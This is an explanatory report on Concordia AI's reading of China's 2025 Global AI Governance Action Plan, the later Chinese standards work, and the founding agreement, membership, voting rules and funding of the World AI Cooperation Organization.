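# Concordia AI's reading of China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan

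## Concordia AI, its newsletter and the 2025 Shanghai conference

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan sets out 13 points on how countries should develop and govern artificial intelligence together. It was released in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main annual AI event. On the same day Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, analysed the plan and the proposal in a special edition of its English-language newsletter.

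Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) gave the Action Plan a mixed assessment. Concordia read the plan's detailed safety proposals as a signal of strong support for international measures such as joint testing and emergency protocols. It found it unclear how the proposals would be carried out, since no government body had publicly taken on the task, and it considered the proposed organization still too vague to judge.

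### A Beijing safety group and its newsletter

Concordia AI describes itself as a social enterprise. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he moved into AI safety and governance, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government site. Tse said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, that he advised OpenAI around 2019 on the release of early language models such as GPT-2 and founded Concordia after returning to Beijing. The group takes part in national standards committees, advises government bodies, helps AI companies write safety frameworks, and convenes experts at large AI conferences in China and Singapore.

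In *AI Safety in China #1* (2023), the first issue of its newsletter, Concordia AI called itself independent and said it had no funding from or ties to any government or political group. It did not name its funders. It said the newsletter would cover China's role in reducing AI risks, above all the extreme risks from frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

Most entries have a "Background" paragraph on the event, a "Content" paragraph on what people said or what a document contains, and an "Implications" paragraph with Concordia's own judgement. For example, a later issue, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, has an entry on China's revised Cybersecurity Law. The entry first reports that the revision of 28 October 2025 added an article on AI, then lists what the article commits the government to support. Concordia concludes only under "Implications" that the article is mainly a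 policy signal and puts no new binding duties on developers. This layout makes it fairly easy to tell reporting from opinion, although choosing what to report is also a judgement.

The special edition probably came out in August 2025, or possibly in the last days of July, but the exact date is uncertain. It describes the conference, which closed on 28 July, in the past tense. It also calls two United Nations bodies on AI "proposed", and Concordia AI later reported that a Chinese vice foreign minister was welcoming them as newly established by 25 September. Either way, Concordia was writing within weeks of the conference, before anyone could have seen much follow-up.

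### Observer and participant

Concordia took part in WAIC as well as reporting on it. It hosted an AI Safety and Governance Forum there, as it had at the previous year's conference, according to Concordia AI (2024). Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading Chinese research institute, wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI models, which the laboratory presented during the conference. Just before the conference opened, Tse took part in a dialogue among Chinese and foreign experts and signed their closing statement. Concordia also co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination, with partners including two Tsinghua University centres and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

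The special edition discloses all of this but does not mention two other ties. An event page from autumn 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore*, lists Tse as AI Governance Advisor to the World AI Conference and an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance. The alliance helped launch the website for a set of voluntary company safety commitments, and the special edition covers that website. It is not clear from the page whether Tse already held both positions in July.

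Concordia AI's staff attended the opening ceremony in person, which let them add to the public record of Li's speech. The organizers published only a summary, and Concordia AI noted that the full remarks had explored some of the topics in greater depth. It could not show its readers what Li had said, so they have to take the observation on trust. The crisis workshop has the same limitation because it ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

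Several things could bias Concordia AI's reading of the plan. The group advises Chinese officials and needs their goodwill to hold events, so it has reasons to be polite about what they produce. It also has an interest in the view that international cooperation with China on safety is possible, since promoting such cooperation is part of its mission. In *Op-Ed*, an extract from an article for *Time* magazine, Tse publicly rejected the claim that China does not care about AI safety and called it a cover for a reckless race.

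None of this proves that the analysis is slanted, and some evidence suggests it isn't. Concordia's main conclusions about the Action Plan and WAICO are doubts, which a promoter of either would not choose to stress. It was just as critical of the company commitments, finding that the published summaries of safety practice were "relatively generic" and contained little about individual firms. There is more reason for concern about its assessment of the framework it produced with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia cited the framework, along with other projects, as a sign that the laboratory was turning its safety ideas into concrete work, so it was partly assessing its own product. An outside assessment would be more useful there than for the Action Plan, whose text anyone can read.

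### The conference and its political weight

WAIC began in 2018 and held its eighth edition in 2025, according to Inc. Arabia's *China Unveils AI Vision As Robots Rule WAIC 2025* (2025). It is both a trade fair and a diplomatic meeting. The news site Sixth Tone reported that around 1,200 representatives from 30 countries attended in 2025, and that more than 800 exhibitors showed products from video generators to humanoid robots. Concordia counted over 100 smaller forums besides the main sessions, including 16 on AI safety and governance, up from 15 the year before.

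Several levels of the Chinese state are involved in the conference. Donghao Lansheng Group, a company owned by the city of Shanghai, runs it. Lingua Sinica, which covers Chinese media and politics, lists among the co-organizers the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency), the ministries for industry and for science, and the internet regulator. The conference is still distinct from the central government, even with ministries as co-organizers, and that distinction is one reason for Concordia's doubts about the Action Plan.

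The conference's political standing had risen quickly. No official of the premier's rank had attended before 2024, when Li, by then premier, gave the opening remarks. That year's conference also produced a Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted in a review of 2024 that it included a ministerial roundtable of more than 30 nations. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected that year's conference to be "an early litmus test" of how seriously China's top leaders would engage. It was cautious about the result because it judged that their immediate priority was innovation for economic growth, despite the concern they had voiced about safety. The conference's standing has risen further since then. DigiChina's *Forum* recorded that President Xi Jinping headlined the 2026 conference, and Fortune (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General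 and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand also attended.

Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, thought a significant aim of the 2025 Shanghai conference was to signal to the international community, including about where Chinese and foreign attitudes to AI safety overlap. A document released there is addressed first to other governments, and is by itself little evidence of what Chinese regulators will require at home.

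### Two earlier documents

The Action Plan had a UN forerunner and a Chinese one, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi put forward in October 2023 as a statement of China's principles for international AI rules. Concordia AI (2023) placed the Initiative among the year's major calls for cooperation, alongside the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit, held in Britain. The Initiative called for respect for national sovereignty, a larger voice for developing countries, and testing of AI systems according to their level of risk. All three appear in the Action Plan, though the Initiative is not named in its official English text. China's science minister did mention the Initiative at the ministerial meeting in Shanghai.

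The UN document, the Global Digital Compact, gets more prominence. Member states adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. It covers digital technology as a whole, including the gap in access between rich and poor countries, and provides for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. China presented a capacity-building project for the Global South at the same UN summit, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Capacity building here means helping countries, mainly developing ones, acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern AI.

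The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) mentions the Compact in the preamble and returns to it as the subject of point 11. There, the plan calls for countries to treat the UN as "the main channel" and to get the panel and the dialogue running early. Neither the Compact nor the Initiative is a treaty, so the Action Plan rests on political commitments that no court can enforce.

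### The release and the American plan

The Trump administration published its own AI plan three days before China released the Action Plan. Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which the legal site Lawfare posted on the afternoon of the American release, dates that release to 23 July, and the Chinese foreign ministry dates the Action Plan to 26 July. CADE's *China unveils Global AI Governance Action Plan two days after US strategy* (2025) gives a shorter gap. Time zones may explain the difference, since mid-afternoon in Washington on the 23rd is already the 24th in Shanghai.

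The two plans have very different aims. The American one is titled "Winning the Race" and, according to Ford, treats AI dominance over China as a foundation of national security. CADE, a project on digital policy, found more emphasis on multilateralism and fair development in the Chinese plan. There is little evidence that China's plan was a response to the American one. The July conference was already scheduled when Carnegie wrote about it in June, and the Action Plan does not mention the United States. Because the plans came out so close together, journalists could easily draw the contrast, whether or not Beijing planned it.

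### One Chinese word for safety and security

It is hard to estimate how much the Action Plan has to do with safety because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In reporting Li's opening remarks about finding a balance, the Taipei Times (2025) wrote of "development and security", while Concordia wrote of development and safety. Point 8 of the plan asks for faster work on technical standards in "security, industry and ethics" in the ministry's English version, but Concordia's summary has safety in place of security. Some Chinese institutions now use both words, as in the "China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework" released at the conference.

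The issue is more than stylistic because the word *anquan* covers very different dangers. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng, a member of Concordia's staff, described official study materials from 2024 that put AI safety in the same class as cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. Guidelines on AI emergencies from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, list illegal content, data leaks and cyberattacks as incidents but do not mention loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Chinese term for "national security" also contains *anquan*, and Fortune reported that Xi has complained of countries "overstretching" the concept of national security in AI.

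Concordia is mainly concerned with severe risks, such as losing control of AI or AI helping people make biological weapons. An official sentence in favour of *anquan* may refer to those risks, or it may refer to political content and stolen data. Often the text does not make clear which is meant, and translating *anquan* as "safety" can make a Chinese commitment look closer to Concordia's concerns than its drafters intended.

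### What the 13 points cover

The first seven points of the plan are mostly about development. They call on countries to seize the opportunities of AI, innovate together, spread AI through industry, build power supplies and data centres, support open-source communities, share good data, and limit AI's energy and water use. Point 8 covers technical standards, and point 9 calls for the public sector to lead in adopting AI. Only point 10 is mainly about safety. Point 11 supports the UN process, point 12 covers capacity building, and point 13 encourages continued dialogue between companies, think tanks and researchers from different countries. Some of the other points also include safety provisions. Point 5 mentions safety guidelines for open-source communities, point 9 mentions regular safety assessments of AI in public services, and point 12 mentions platforms for mutual recognition, through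 which countries would accept each other's safety test results.

Point 10 is the longest of the Action Plan's thirteen points, at roughly 160 words in English, but makes up only about a tenth of the document. It also includes a sentence on data security and personal information, which has little to do with frontier risks. Concordia's summary lists seven safety provisions and describes the passages on the UN and on standards, but covers innovation, infrastructure and sustainability in a single phrase. That is a reasonable choice for a newsletter about AI safety, but someone who knew the Action Plan only from the special edition would probably think it focuses more on safety than it does.

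## The Action Plan's safety provisions and Concordia's doubts about implementation

In its special edition, Concordia AI listed seven safety provisions in the Action Plan, most from point 10, the plan's main safety point. The table matches Concordia's list to the official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It has eight rows because Concordia's second provision combines material from two points.

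| Provision in Concordia's list | Point | Verbs in the official text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, mitigation and emergency response | 10 | "conduct", "propose", "promote" |
| Risk testing and evaluation systems | 10 | "build" |
| Mutual recognition of safety tests | 12 | "encourage" |
| Sharing of threat information | 10 | "promote" |
| More research spending | 10 | "increase" |
| Traceability systems | 10 | "explore" |
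| Open-source compliance system and safety guidelines | 5 | "promote", "clarify and implement" |
| Exchange of best practices | 10 | "advocate for" |

### What the provisions would require

The plan calls for "timely" risk assessment, followed by measures aimed at the risks it reveals. It doesn't specify which systems need assessment or whether developers, governments or outside experts should carry it out. To prepare for emergencies, companies would need to know which incidents to report and to whom, and officials would need the power to suspend a service. For cross-border incidents, governments would also need contacts abroad who could act quickly.

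A testing system would need agreed methods, qualified laboratories and access to the models. Mutual recognition is harder because each country would also have to trust another's laboratories. The official text lists the testing platforms among the ways leading AI countries could help developing countries, alongside joint laboratories, training programmes and events that match suppliers with customers. This is more modest than the single international scheme suggested by Concordia's phrase, "shared platforms for mutually recognized AI safety testing". A government with no laboratory of its own could use results from elsewhere, but this is a form of aid and would not necessarily involve China and the United States accepting each other's tests of their most capable models.

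Sharing threat information would mean governments and companies warning each other about attacks, newly found weaknesses or patterns of misuse. Both have reasons to hold back, since a warning can expose a flaw in a product or reveal what an intelligence service knows. Concordia described this provision as a global framework, which is a stronger commitment than the text contains. The ministry's English version mentions only sharing information on safety risks and threats. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers a little more specifically to threat information but has no separate framework for sharing it.

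Concordia also tied research investment more closely to safety than the plan does. It listed increased investment in interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), transparency and safety. In the plan, the investment is in "technological research and development" generally, and improving interpretability, transparency and safety is a separate aim later in the sentence. The plan gives no amount and does not identify who should pay.

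Traceability would require records linking an AI output or action to the service that produced it, and perhaps to the user who asked for it. Investigators could use these records to find the source of a fraud or a cyberattack. The provision covers AI services, so it may not apply to a model that someone downloads and runs on a private machine.

Open-source models raise that problem directly, because a developer who has published a model cannot recall it or control how others modify it. Safety guidelines for open-source communities could, for example, require tests before release. Such rules would fill a gap in China. In a later issue, Concordia AI reported on a *Science* article in which Chinese legal and industry experts wrote that the country's AI rules focus on service providers and exempt the open-sourcing of models. However, Point 5 is mainly about making open-source AI easier to share,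 and the safety guidelines take up part of one sentence.

The exchange of best practices is the least demanding of the seven. Conferences and a website could satisfy it.

### What the list leaves out

Under point 9, governments should regularly assess the AI systems they use in public services such as healthcare, education and transport. Concordia did not list this safety provision, but it is arguably among the more practical proposals in the plan. It is clear who should act and on which systems, and a government could start without other countries' agreement.

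The list also omits three other provisions. Point 10 calls for "categorized and tiered management", meaning stricter controls for riskier kinds of AI, and for secure development standards. Point 13 encourages AI companies from different countries to cooperate on ethics and safety in particular fields. These omissions don't change the overall picture much, but Chinese standards bodies have since developed tiered management in more detail than any other part of point 10.

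### Wording that binds nobody

The preamble calls on "all parties" to take "concrete and effective actions". Most of the sentences that follow begin with "we need to", but the plan never defines "we". It has no signatories, reporting duties or penalties. Even where it uses firmer verbs, such as "build" and "increase", it names no one responsible for the work or the funding. Vague wording is useful in diplomacy because a government can endorse it without changing any law, but it also makes failure hard to detect.

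The Action Plan does not mention frontier risks such as biological weapons or loss of control, although speakers at the same conference raised both. The closest it comes is a reference to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and the principle that AI should be safe and controllable. It sets no capability threshold at which a developer should add safeguards or stop. It also sets no deadlines, and only the passage on the two proposed United Nations bodies conveys any urgency.

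### Concordia's two reasons for doubt

Despite such wording, Concordia AI saw strong support in the plan for international safety measures, and a growing view that safety belongs in capacity building and open-source development. Two of the safety provisions appear in points about other subjects, which supports the second observation.

Concordia had doubts about implementation because the plan was released under the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and because it had no public implementing body or clear mechanism.

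The first reason is accurate about the release, but the government soon took steps to adopt the text as its own. The State Council, China's cabinet, carried Xinhua's full text on its website on the day of the release, and the foreign ministry published the English version that night. Four days later China's ambassador to the UN sent the plan to the Secretary-General. In the accompanying letter, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, Fu (2025) asked him to circulate the plan as a General Assembly document and presented it as a further step in implementing the Global Digital Compact. The request shows that Beijing was willing to put the plan forward officially, though circulation does not mean that the Assembly endorsed it.

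Premier Li Qiang's part is less clear. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), credits him with announcing the plan. Concordia's staff heard his speech, but their account credits him only with proposing a new organization and attributes the plan to the conference. Liu (2025) wrote in *A new paradigm*, an opinion article on the website of the state newspaper China Daily, that "China and global partners" had jointly initiated the plan, but the official text names no partners.

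The ambassador's letter to the UN makes it difficult to argue that the plan was merely a conference paper. But official backing did not give any ministry a task, and the letter did not address this, so Concordia's second reason for doubt was the stronger one.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The two UN bodies have made the most visible progress of everything the plan supports. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 12 February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. They serve in a personal capacity and report annually on the evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Concordia considered both more oriented towards applications, capacity building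 and institutions, which may shape what they bring to the panel. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) records that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings.

The Action Plan deserves little credit for the two bodies because the Global Digital Compact had provided for them ten months earlier, although China's continued support probably helped. The United States objects to the whole approach. Concordia AI reported that at the Security Council in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The US government later called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The plan's "main channel" therefore lacks the support of the country where several of the leading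 AI companies are based.

### Chinese standards work already under way

On 22 September 2025, less than two months after the plan's release, TC260 published its guidelines on AI emergencies. At first glance, they look like a direct result of point 10. According to Concordia AI, they grade incidents on four levels, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would be at the top level, for example, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data at the second. Under the guidelines, service providers should form response teams, hold drills and monitor their systems. They should also contain incidents, if necessary by suspending the service, and report significant ones to regulators.

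Concordia linked the guidelines to a call by President Xi Jinping in April 2025, three months before the plan, and found them very similar to China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents. The guidelines cover companies' procedures and duties to regulators, while the plan is about cooperation between countries. Concordia thought that eventually the procedures could help with frontier risks and governments might learn from each other's systems.

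TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). Concordia AI noted at the time that the framework already included frontier risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in version 2.0, released in September 2025, about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. Within weeks of the conference, Chinese technical experts were discussing dangers in a domestic document that the Action Plan does not mention.

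Version 2.0 also indicates what tiered management might look like. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. The first version introduced only the concept of grading AI systems. TC260 has since produced version 3.0, which Concordia AI covered in its brief of 23 September 2026.

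The release of a framework every September suggests a domestic routine that began before the Action Plan and would probably have continued without it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the updates as a way for the internet regulator to keep its influence while avoiding new binding rules. If so, the frameworks would be more detailed than the plan but still not law.

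The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, launched a safety benchmark in 2024 and expanded it in February 2026. Concordia AI says the new version covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks, and Concordia could not tell when the academy would test for the rest.

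Mutual recognition of evaluation results had made little progress by March 2026, eight months after the plan. That month TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, the most relevant Chinese standards group, under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, Zhou called for stronger international cooperation, such as exploring ways for countries to recognize each other's evaluation results. TC260 did not include mutual recognition in the 2026 priorities it published a few days later.

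There was also little sign of new open-source rules by then. Concordia AI summarized a paper by Tongji University law scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, who found that China lacked adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track their spread. They did not think current models urgently needed regulation, but warned that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. They proposed a permanent assessment centre and stricter treatment for highly capable models that are easy to misuse.

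Yao, whose team at Fudan University in Shanghai reviewed the year since the plan, was more positive and saw global AI governance moving from principles towards working institutions and projects. The Chinese contributions Yao lists under the plan are mostly about development, such as open-source models, training and digital infrastructure. The team also found that safety had lost some of its emphasis in national policies around the world. The review is therefore better evidence of progress on the plan's development points than on point 10.

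### The action plans of July 2026

China released two further action plans at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, this time with ministries publicly involved. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, and other government departments issued a plan on AI cooperation and development, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). The industry ministry guided the second plan, on AI ethics, and Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that the ministry would work with international organizations to carry it out. Concordia had found no such commitment for the 2025 plan.

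The seventh of the cooperation plan's eight parts is about safety, and much of it repeats point 10. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) gives an English version whose proposal for open platforms and best practices is almost identical to the one in point 10. The Chinese text, in Yicai's *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026), also keeps the passages on emergency response, misuse, interpretability and transparency. The open-source compliance system and safety guidelines reappear in another part of the plan.

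Other provisions have become narrower or disappeared. Countries are now to share information about cybersecurity threats, whereas the 2025 plan covered threats to AI safety in general. The call for more research investment has become a call to study how to improve interpretability, transparency and safety. Risk assessment, testing systems, traceability and mutual recognition are missing. Tiered risk control does appear in the ethics plan, which leaves countries to apply it according to their own conditions.

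The missing items include joint testing, which Concordia had given as an example of China's strong support for international safety measures. This omission suggests that international testing was not a priority for the ministries that drafted the new plan. It does not prove that Beijing has dropped the idea, because the plan is mainly about development and TC260 is still working on testing at home. The cooperation plan also has no deadlines or budget and does not divide its eight parts among the departments that issued it.

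The World AI Cooperation Organization could also take on this work. The day before the two plans came out, 29 countries agreed to establish it, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*.

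## The World AI Cooperation Organization, from proposal to signed agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at the opening of the 2025 conference, when China had published almost nothing about it. State media then published a short announcement, which Concordia AI summarized in its special edition. The organization would have three goals: deepening cooperation on innovation, promoting inclusive development to narrow the AI gap between countries, and coordinating governance so that AI is beneficial. Its headquarters would "tentatively" be in Shanghai. TechNode's *China proposes new global AI cooperation organization* (2025) described the proposal as a response to the needs of the Global South, broadly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

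At the conference's ministerial meeting, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help with the organization's initial design. His invitation suggests that Beijing had not settled the details, or at least wanted partners to feel that the body was partly theirs. None of the three goals was explicitly about risk, although coordinated governance could include it.

Concordia AI thought the organization could become a significant part of China's AI diplomacy, but that too little was public to judge its impact. It took the word "tentatively" as a sign of early planning and noted that there was no timeline. It also had no draft or list of interested countries to examine, which limited what it could conclude.

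### Repeated promises, few details

On 25 September 2025, Ma told the United Nations that the organization could complement the two new UN bodies on AI. President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea, and defined the organization's role more specifically as cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Concordia AI saw continued commitment in these statements, but wrote in issue 23 of its newsletter that the organization's timeline, leadership and structure remained unclear.

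China was still welcoming all parties to join in June 2026, when Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) relayed a Xinhua report. The signing took place a month later, and it is unclear how much other governments had shaped the text by then. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, called WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state, China".

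### The signatories

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. As an independent organization, it is not a UN agency.

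The signatories extend beyond China's closest partners. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Magliveras adds South Africa, Kenya and most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and the Chinese ministry's account includes Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the regional communications body RCC, also lists Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. None of these accounts names the United States or any European Union member as a signatory.

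Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam brought the total to 37. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Xinhua, which did not name the newest one.

The term "founding member" overstates the status of some of these countries. Signing shows that a government intends to join, but it normally has to ratify the agreement before the obligations apply to it. Countries that did not sign can apply to join later, subject to the Council's approval. Magliveras found no other membership criteria in the agreement.

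### Purposes and functions

Magliveras went through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way and make it available to all;
- to expand international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development;
- to bridge the AI divide by making the technology and related services more accessible;
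- to address AI's risks, challenges and impacts collectively, while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI.

The fourth purpose makes dealing with risk an explicit aim, which the 2025 announcement, as Concordia summarized it, did not. It does not specify which risks, so, like the Action Plan, it could cover anything from faulty medical software to loss of control over AI.

Article 3 lists WAICO's functions, most of which concern development. The organization would build a platform to match supply with demand among members, support capacity building, and encourage joint research and open-source work. It would also align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, the three subjects Xi had named at APEC. Under the same function, it would promote interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together) and the sharing of best practices. The remaining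 functions are to promote global governance in line with the UN process and to cooperate with other international organizations.

No function in Magliveras's list is specifically about safety. The list omits testing models, reporting incidents, warning other members of a threat and responding to an emergency, all of which the Action Plan had proposed in some form a year earlier. Members could still do such work under the function on rules and standards. For example, they could agree on a common way to test whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, and then accept one another's results. The agreement allows this but, on his account, does not require it.

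Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI. In September 2025, Ma warned the UN Security Council about lethal autonomous weapons and the misuse of AI by terrorists. The limit appears to exclude such weapons from WAICO's work, but terrorist misuse could still fall within it, since a terrorist might use an ordinary commercial or open-source model.

### How the Council would vote

WAICO has two organs, a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. The Council holds an annual plenary session, elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", and can create subsidiary bodies. The agreement does not define the chairperson's powers, but Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to do so.

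Under Article 7, the Council decides by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting", and at least two-thirds of all member states must attend for the meeting to be valid. Fractions round up, because 13 votes out of 20 is 65 per cent, less than two-thirds. The table applies the rule to three sizes of membership, assuming that nobody abstains.

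| Member states | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all members attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, writing that any 13 votes would carry a decision if the organization had 29 members, and that one vote would be enough if it had three. Neither figure fits the rule he quotes if everyone present votes, because the rule requires 14 votes when 20 members vote and two votes when two members vote.

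Abstentions can reduce the required votes to his figures. In the UN General Assembly, "present and voting" covers only members that vote for or against, and WAICO will probably read the phrase the same way, although its rules of procedure could define it differently. On that reading, if one of 20 members present abstains, 13 of the remaining 19 votes are enough. If five abstain, ten votes are enough, just over a third of a 29-member organization. If only two of three members attend and one abstains, the other can decide alone.

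The three-member case matters because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras worried that WAICO might then become a bilateral arrangement. His concern still holds with the arithmetic corrected, because two members could hold a valid meeting without the third, or outvote it if it attended.

In a larger organization, China's formal power would be modest. The voting rules Magliveras describes include no veto and no extra votes for large countries. If all 29 original signatories joined and voted, China would need nine others to block a proposal and 19 others to pass one. Any control would have to come from other sources, such as hosting the headquarters, supplying experts or paying a large part of the costs.

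### Funding

Members would pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The Union has ten contribution classes and an additional class for the least developed countries. The Council could also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras could not immediately see why the drafters had chosen the postal model. Members could leave with at least a year's written notice but would still owe any unpaid contributions.

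WAICO could also accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organization's purposes. This condition would matter most if an AI company offered money while WAICO was working on standards for the company's products. The Council would be responsible for enforcing it, and its members might include that company's home government.

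### Where things stood by December 2026

China ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 by a vote of its legislature's Standing Committee, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. The Russian government followed with a decision to accept the agreement, published on 18 November. Russia's foreign ministry was to notify China, according to the state news agency Sputnik (2026). Acceptance usually has the same legal effect as ratification, so China and Russia would provide two of the three ratifications needed. It is unclear whether a third country had followed by early December, and therefore whether the agreement was in force.

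WAICO was not yet a working organization in early November. According to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that China would push to get it operating, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. He named no leader, budget or safety project. That is weak evidence that none existed, because he was answering a question about ratification and preparations may have gone further than he described. But the Council cannot formally set members' contributions until the agreement is in force.

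The agreement sets out the organization's basic structure, which settles one of the three questions Concordia raised in issue 23. Who would lead the organization and when it would begin work were still unclear. Concordia's 2025 doubts were about a proposal with no public text, so they are not a judgment of the agreement that followed.

### A seat for countries left out

China's main argument for WAICO is that the countries with the least influence over AI should have more say in how the world governs it. A commentary in the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily (2026) argued that technology was moving much faster than governance and that developing countries were badly underrepresented. Xi called WAICO a major step in responding to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The same report quoted Guterres as saying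 AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

There is a good case for this, because many governments will use AI systems they had no part in building and may have few people able to judge whether a system is safe for a hospital or a power grid. According to Magliveras, WAICO's members have equal votes in the Council. He also noted that membership is open to all states, so nothing in the agreement formally excludes Western countries.

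Supporters can also argue that WAICO would add to the UN's work, as Ma suggested in 2025. The agreement calls for convergence with the UN process, and Guterres described the organization as a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance. The UN panel and dialogue can assess evidence and hold discussions, but they do not run training programmes or match buyers with suppliers, which a body with its own budget and staff could do.

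### A rival organization and a route for Chinese technology

Critics see a Chinese attempt to lead global AI governance outside the institutions where Western countries have the most influence. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, puts that interpretation in its title. DigiChina likewise saw the conference as a chance for Beijing to pitch an alternative model for global AI development. Magliveras thought WAICO's promoters were aiming mainly at Asia and Africa, and possibly Latin America, and were not much concerned with Western states. He expected that some governments would never join because they already had their own binding rules, as the European Union does.

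He also suggested that WAICO could gain influence over the UN by agreeing on binding rules first. Neither of the UN's new AI bodies can produce binding law, and he thought the UN would find it hard to leave WAICO's rules out of its own discussions. But the functions he lists are aligning rules, building consensus and sharing practices, and none of them clearly gives the Council power to impose AI rules on members. WAICO could adopt binding rules later, though governments that joined for training and technology might resist them.

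The commercial concern has a firmer basis in the agreement. A platform that matches supply with demand would favour whichever members had the most to sell. Xinhua put the value of China's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 175 billion US dollars) in 2025 and counted over 6,200 AI companies. Common technical standards could strengthen that position if they were based on Chinese ones, because Chinese products would already comply. Buyers might still benefit from cheaper systems and more choice, so a commercial advantage for China would not by itself make WAICO bad for its other members.

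Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, is more worried about politics. Its *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) points to the political and ideological restrictions in Chinese models and warns that such standards may influence AI systems beyond China. WAICO had issued no standards when the report came out, so the warning is about what could happen, but it is a reasonable concern about an organization meant to align governance rules.

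### What this could mean for safety

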